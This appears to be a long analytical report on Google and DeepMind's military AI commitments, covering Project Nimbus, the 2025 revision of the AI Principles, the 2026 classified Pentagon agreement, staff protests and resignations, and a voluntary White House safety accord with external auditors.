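In May 2026 DeepMind employees in London asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, as their representatives. They wanted Google to restore its ban on AI for weapons and mass surveillance, set up independent ethics oversight, and let staff refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Staff in London Launch Union Drive Over Military AI Deals*. John Chadfield, a union official, described the aim as "holding Google to its own ethical standards" in Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns*.

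Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks did not satisfy the unions, and on 12 November they asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that rules on such disputes, to allow a ballot, as Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reported. Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and had listened to both supporters and opponents of a union.

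Even if the union wins the ballot, it might not win its ethical demands. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported on 1 December that a vote was expected soon. Management's legal position, it reported, was that staff could bargain over matters such as holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts they worked on. If management is right, the union's strongest leverage on ethics would be the threat that scarce researchers might leave.

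Steinhorn also described a clause in DeepMind's employment contract that bars researchers for life from disparaging the company. Sofia Liguori, a former researcher, made the clause public, and the company is now looking to amend it. Such clauses make outside oversight harder, because outsiders often rely on former employees to learn what happened inside a company.

### The argument from democratic authority

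All these critics wanted stronger limits on Google's military work, but defence officials objected to the limits. They argued that the American armed forces answer to an elected president and to Congress, while nobody elected Google's executives or the engineers who signed petitions. In their view, if each supplier applies its own ethics, private companies end up deciding which weapons a democracy can have.

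Two of Google's most prominent critics on this side were Robert Work, the former deputy defence secretary who had set up Project Maven, and General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Both contrasted Google's withdrawal from Maven with its AI research in China. Dunford told a Senate committee in March 2019 that Google's work there indirectly benefited the Chinese military. They were accusing Google of inconsistency, and it could have answered that charge equally well by leaving China or by returning to Maven.

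Hassabis has since made a related argument from inside Google. According to Turner, Hassabis justified the company's change of position on weapons by saying it needed to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail. Turner replied that Google could accept this and still refuse particular uses, for example by supplying missile defence but not weapons that choose their own human targets.

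There is also a practical worry that a supplier may walk away. In March 2026 The New York Times reported, in a passage Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to depend on Google because staff protests had led it to give up Maven.

The best reply to the democratic objection is that declining a contract takes no decision away from a government. The Pentagon could still run Maven with its other contractors, including Clarifai, and Congress could still pass laws on military AI. A company that refuses to sell a product is only deciding what it will make, as companies routinely do.

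This reply is weaker when only a few companies can build the best systems, because the government may have to go without if they all refuse. It also applies better to a simple refusal than to a sale with conditions. Under Turner's framework, the company would keep monitoring how the military used its AI and could suspend the service within 72 hours if it suspected a breach. A general could reasonably object to that in wartime, although the government would have agreed to the terms.

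Contract terms matter more where the law sets few limits. Lawfare noted that the Pentagon appears to be buying AI through agreements outside its main procurement rules, which would leave the limits to negotiation between the two sides. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs' guardrails from government overreach* (2026) defended company limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons as essential while there is no meaningful legal oversight. The group was responding to the Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic, a Google rival that had refused to remove such limits from its contract. The government's ability to punish a company for refusing undercuts the objection that such companies are overriding democracy.

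Turner's framework also leaves room for democratic authority, because the company could retire its rules if Congress passed substantial laws on the same uses. Defenders of the Pentagon can answer that existing law already reflects what Congress has chosen to forbid. Turner responds that legislators wrote the surveillance laws before AI could analyse everyone's data at once, so the lack of a ban doesn't mean they consented to that use.

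### Where the sides part

Three disagreements run through these arguments, and Google's later conduct bears on each of them:

1. **Can internal review refuse valuable business?** Google has refused some products that would have sold. Its critics doubt that reviewers could stop a contract that senior executives badly wanted.
2. **Was staff pressure the real check?** If it was, Google's limits should have weakened as employees lost influence, whatever the review process looked like on paper.
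3. **Does a rule bind a company that can rewrite it?** A public promise at least makes a retreat visible, and possibly costly. The critics' answer is that a company will drop the promise when keeping it costs more.

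## Whether the principles held: Project Nimbus, the 2025 revision and the 2026 Pentagon agreement

### Project Nimbus

In May 2021 Google announced that it would take part in Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government and military. Amazon is the other supplier. The AI Principles were then almost three years old and still contained the four exclusions.

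Google knew about the risks of Project Nimbus before it signed the contract. In December 2024, The New York Times described documents that staff had prepared for executives four months before the deal was announced (the article also appeared in Deccan Herald as *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*). In them, Google's lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants warned that its services could facilitate human rights violations, including in the West Bank, because the customers would include Israel's Ministry of Defense and its security agency.

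The consultants came from BSR, which had also assessed Google's celebrity recognition tool. They gave Google three main pieces of advice:

- Do not sell AI tools to Israel's military or other sensitive customers.
- Check that customers are using the services as intended.
- Write the AI Principles into the contract, so that Israel would commit itself not to use Nimbus for weapons or surveillance, or to harm people.

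Google had withheld AI from sensitive customers in other countries, but not in Israel. The Israeli government left the AI Principles out of the contract, but Google obtained the right to suspend customers who broke its terms of service or its acceptable use policy, which prohibits undermining people's legal rights.

That right may have little practical effect. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) quoted an internal assessment that Google would have "very limited visibility" into what its customers did. If Google's terms conflicted with Israel's requirements, the interpretation that most favoured the customer would prevail. When reporters asked whether Google could end the service, a lawyer at Israel's finance ministry said the tender rules did not allow it. Israel can extend the contract for up to 23 years.

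Google has answered that Nimbus is not aimed at sensitive, classified or military work connected with weapons or intelligence. It says that Israeli ministries use its ordinary commercial cloud and have agreed to its policies. It also says that it followed a consistent review process that included the AI Principles. The principles offer some support for Google's position, because one of their tests was whether a technology was unique or widely available, and Amazon was selling similar services under the same contract.

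But Google expected the Ministry of Defense to be its biggest Nimbus customer, spending about $525 million by 2028, compared with $208 million from the rest of the central government. A defence ministry has many harmless uses for computers, such as payroll, but with so little visibility Google could not easily have checked that the ministry kept to them.

Nimbus is a harder test of internal review than the facial recognition case, because executives wanted the business. Google expected $1.26 billion over seven years, a small amount for a company with $258 billion in sales in 2021. But Google Cloud was far behind Amazon and Microsoft, and the contract would help it win other military customers. Google's advisers identified the main risks before the company signed, and it went ahead anyway. Google has not published its AI Principles review of Nimbus, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers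 approved the contract or executives overruled them.

Employee protests did not change the decision either. In April 2024, during the war in Gaza, workers held sit-ins against Nimbus at two Google offices. Police arrested nine of them, and Google dismissed about 50 workers for taking part in protests. In October it banned unauthorised signs and whiteboard messages in its offices.

### The 2025 revision

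On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the 2018 principles with a shorter text under three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The new text no longer included the list of applications that Google would not pursue.

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall harm | Excluded, unless Google believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks | Google develops AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks |
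| Weapons | Excluded if injuring people was the principal purpose or implementation | No mention |
| Surveillance | Excluded if it violated internationally accepted norms | No mention |
| International law and human rights | Excluded if the technology's purpose contravened widely accepted principles | Google uses "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align with those principles, and with user goals and social responsibility |

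The first exclusion had always required weighing benefits against risks, so the revision changed it little. It changed the exclusions on weapons and surveillance much more. Google did not announce that it would build weapons, but a reviewer can no longer object to a weapon by saying that Google does not build them at all. The reviewer can still argue that a particular weapon would do more harm than good.

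The promise of due diligence is new, and Nimbus shows that it may achieve little if the customer controls the information. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that Google's inability to screen how Israel used its services "flies against the whole idea of due diligence". The word "appropriate" also lets Google decide how much human oversight is enough.

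Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave Google's reasons in a blog post. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) quotes their view that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights. They cited global competition in a more complex geopolitical landscape. They wanted companies and governments that share these values to work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

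This is a reasonable argument for dropping a ban on weapons, since democracies need weapons to defend themselves. It is a weaker argument for dropping the surveillance exclusion, which covered only surveillance that violated international norms. A company that wanted democratic values to prevail could have kept that rule.

Critics suspected that politics and business mattered more. Google published the revision two weeks after Sundar Pichai attended Donald Trump's second inauguration. When the news agency AFP asked about the missing promises, a spokesperson referred the agency to the blog post, which did not mention them. According to Alex Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Hassabis insisted in 2026 that the principles "haven't changed". The text had changed, so he may have meant Google's underlying values.

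The critics who said that a company could rewrite its own rules were right. In 2018 Google had reserved the right to revise its list of exclusions, and it needed nobody's permission to delete the list. The public promise made the change visible, as its defenders had expected, but the bad publicity did not make Google restore the exclusions.

### The 2026 Pentagon agreement

On Monday 27 April 2026, Google amended an existing contract with the Pentagon to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The Information, a technology news site, reported the next day that the terms allow the Pentagon to use the models for "any lawful government purpose".

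On 1 May the Pentagon, which now calls itself the War Department, named Google among eight companies that would supply AI to its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the purpose as "lawful operational use" and says the agreements will help make the American military "an AI-first fighting force".

Google told Reuters that it still believed nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The contract similarly states that Google's technology "is not intended for" such uses and "should not be used for" them. Experts told Nolan that this wording placed no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Google has no veto over how the military uses its models, and it must adjust their safety filters if the government asks.

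Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, compared the agreement with OpenAI's contract for classified work. OpenAI seemed to have obtained a contractual guarantee against some kinds of mass domestic surveillance, while Google had not. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that other clauses could undermine the guarantee.

A requirement that uses be "lawful" also permits more than it may seem to. Legal experts told Nolan that American agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which could in practice amount to mass surveillance. The Pentagon agreement requires only that a use be lawful, whereas Google had concluded in 2022 that acceptable surveillance must also be legitimate, necessary and proportionate.

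Internal review still appears to have worked in some cases. In February, Google had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. The Next Web interpreted the two decisions to mean that Google was distinguishing between selling general-purpose AI and building specific weapons, but doubted that the distinction meant much on classified networks.

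The distinction has a basis in the 2018 principles, which asked reviewers to consider whether Google was offering a general tool or building something custom. It is easy to apply when Google signs a contract, because the purpose of a custom system such as a drone swarm is clear. It doesn't help much afterwards, when the military could use a general-purpose model to choose targets without telling Google. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini were still too slow and large to run inside a drone. The researcher worried more that the agreement would set a precedent for later, more capable systems.

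### The staff response

On the day Google signed, employees sent Pichai an open letter asking him to refuse classified military work. They did not want AI used "in inhumane or extremely harmful ways", including lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Early reports counted between 560 and 580 signatures. Tech Newsday's *Google signs Pentagon AI deal despite internal employee opposition* (2026) put the number above 600 two days later and said senior leaders had signed. By early May the number had reached about 1,000, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan.

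Google did not change course. It told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the American military and planned to continue. It did not explicitly acknowledge the new agreement in the memo, and the researcher said many colleagues still had not heard of the agreement.

Several people resigned over the following months. René Mayrhofer, a Google director, left in June. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported that he had come to see the decision as "unavoidable". Turner published his account of leaving DeepMind in July. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, resigned in early October, and Sofia Liguori followed later that month.

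Liguori had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power more efficiently through electricity grids. She began to question her job when she learned about Nimbus. The day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). In her resignation letter, she wrote that she no longer believed the company's technology would benefit society overall.

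Liguori and Kirsch also spoke to the BBC. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) summarises the BBC's 21 October report in Chinese. Kirsch said that Google's oversight was too weak for military and classified work, and that the company seemed to know little about how the Pentagon would use its AI. Liguori said that colleagues feared for their careers if they spoke up. A Google spokesperson replied that the company reviewed public-sector contracts under its AI Principles and acceptable use policy, that staff could raise concerns safely, and that Google prohibited retaliation.

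The protest was smaller than the one against Project Maven and achieved much less:

| | 2018: Project Maven | 2026: classified agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Google's technology | Software to recognise objects in drone images | General-purpose Gemini models |
| Signatures | About 4,000 | About 1,000 by early May |
| Known resignations | About a dozen, mostly in May | At least four by late October |
| Google's response | Did not renew the contract and published the AI Principles | Kept the agreement and defended military work |

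The comparison is slightly unfair to the later protesters, because letting a contract expire, as Google did with Maven, is easier than withdrawing from an agreement it has just signed. But Google's leaders also apologised within days in 2018 and promised new rules, and they made no similar concession in 2026.

### Why the outcome was different

Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, thinks workers have lost leverage. She told Fortune that layoffs had weakened them and that companies hoped AI might replace engineers. Google had also made it harder to organise by closing mailing lists after Maven. The Nimbus dismissals in 2024 probably discouraged others from protesting, and Google's silence about the Pentagon agreement kept some potential supporters from learning of it.

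This explanation fits the small number of signatures, but it explains less well why Google wanted the work. The company had signed the Nimbus contract in 2021, long before the dismissals, and joined Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle in a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in 2022. Staff pressure was an important check in 2018, but management became more willing to accept military work before Google removed the written exclusions.

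Government pressure had also increased. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Google could reasonably fear similar treatment, which might have cost it far more than one contract.

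That threat probably influenced the terms Google accepted in April 2026. It cannot explain Nimbus or the 2025 revision, which both came before the Anthropic dispute. If Bullock's comparison is right, the threat also does not fully explain why Google accepted weaker terms than OpenAI, because OpenAI was also negotiating with the Pentagon.

Attitudes to military AI had also changed across the industry. Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University who studies technology companies' military business, told The New York Times in 2024 that they had grown increasingly comfortable with such work. By 2026 most of Google's main rivals had similar agreements, so a refusal would have made it stand out, whereas in 2018 it had risked looking unusually willing to help the military. Hassabis and Manyika's argument about democracies gave executives a principled reason to take part, whether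 or not it was their main one.

The deleted exclusions probably mattered less than these changes. Google could have argued that the weapons exclusion did not apply, because injuring people was not Gemini's principal purpose. The surveillance exclusion would have been harder to reconcile with "any lawful government purpose", because surveillance can be legal in the United States and still violate international norms. If the old text had remained, staff could have accused Google of breaking its own rule instead of having to persuade executives that the agreement was wrong.

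The best explanation combines all four factors. Google's leaders had wanted more government business for years, and the revision removed a public commitment that might have embarrassed them. The Pentagon then made it risky to refuse, while employees had become too weak to make it equally risky to accept. Executives have not published their deliberations, so the available evidence doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

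### External auditors

Outside scrutiny may soon return in a different form. On 29 September 2026 Google and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. They promised four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
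2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). They also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a board committee meeting by the same date. The auditors had no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

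In some ways this is a stronger arrangement than ATEAC, which could only give advice. The auditors will have a defined task and report to a board committee responsible for making sure the company fixes problems. But Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the accord is voluntary and that the government announced no way to enforce it. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks.

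The audits also do not appear to cover Google's choice of customers or what those customers do with its models. An auditor could find that Gemini resists hackers and refuses to help make a biological weapon without having any reason to ask whether the Pentagon should use it to select targets. It is unclear whether the audits will cover versions of the models on classified networks, where the government can have Google change the safety filters.

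In 2025, shareholders proposed that an independent firm audit how Google determines whether customers' surveillance, censorship or military uses of its products contribute to human rights harms in conflict zones. Alphabet's board recommended voting against the proposal. According to The Intercept, the board argued that Google's existing oversight was sufficient and cited the AI Principles, from which Google had removed the limits on weapons and surveillance three months earlier.
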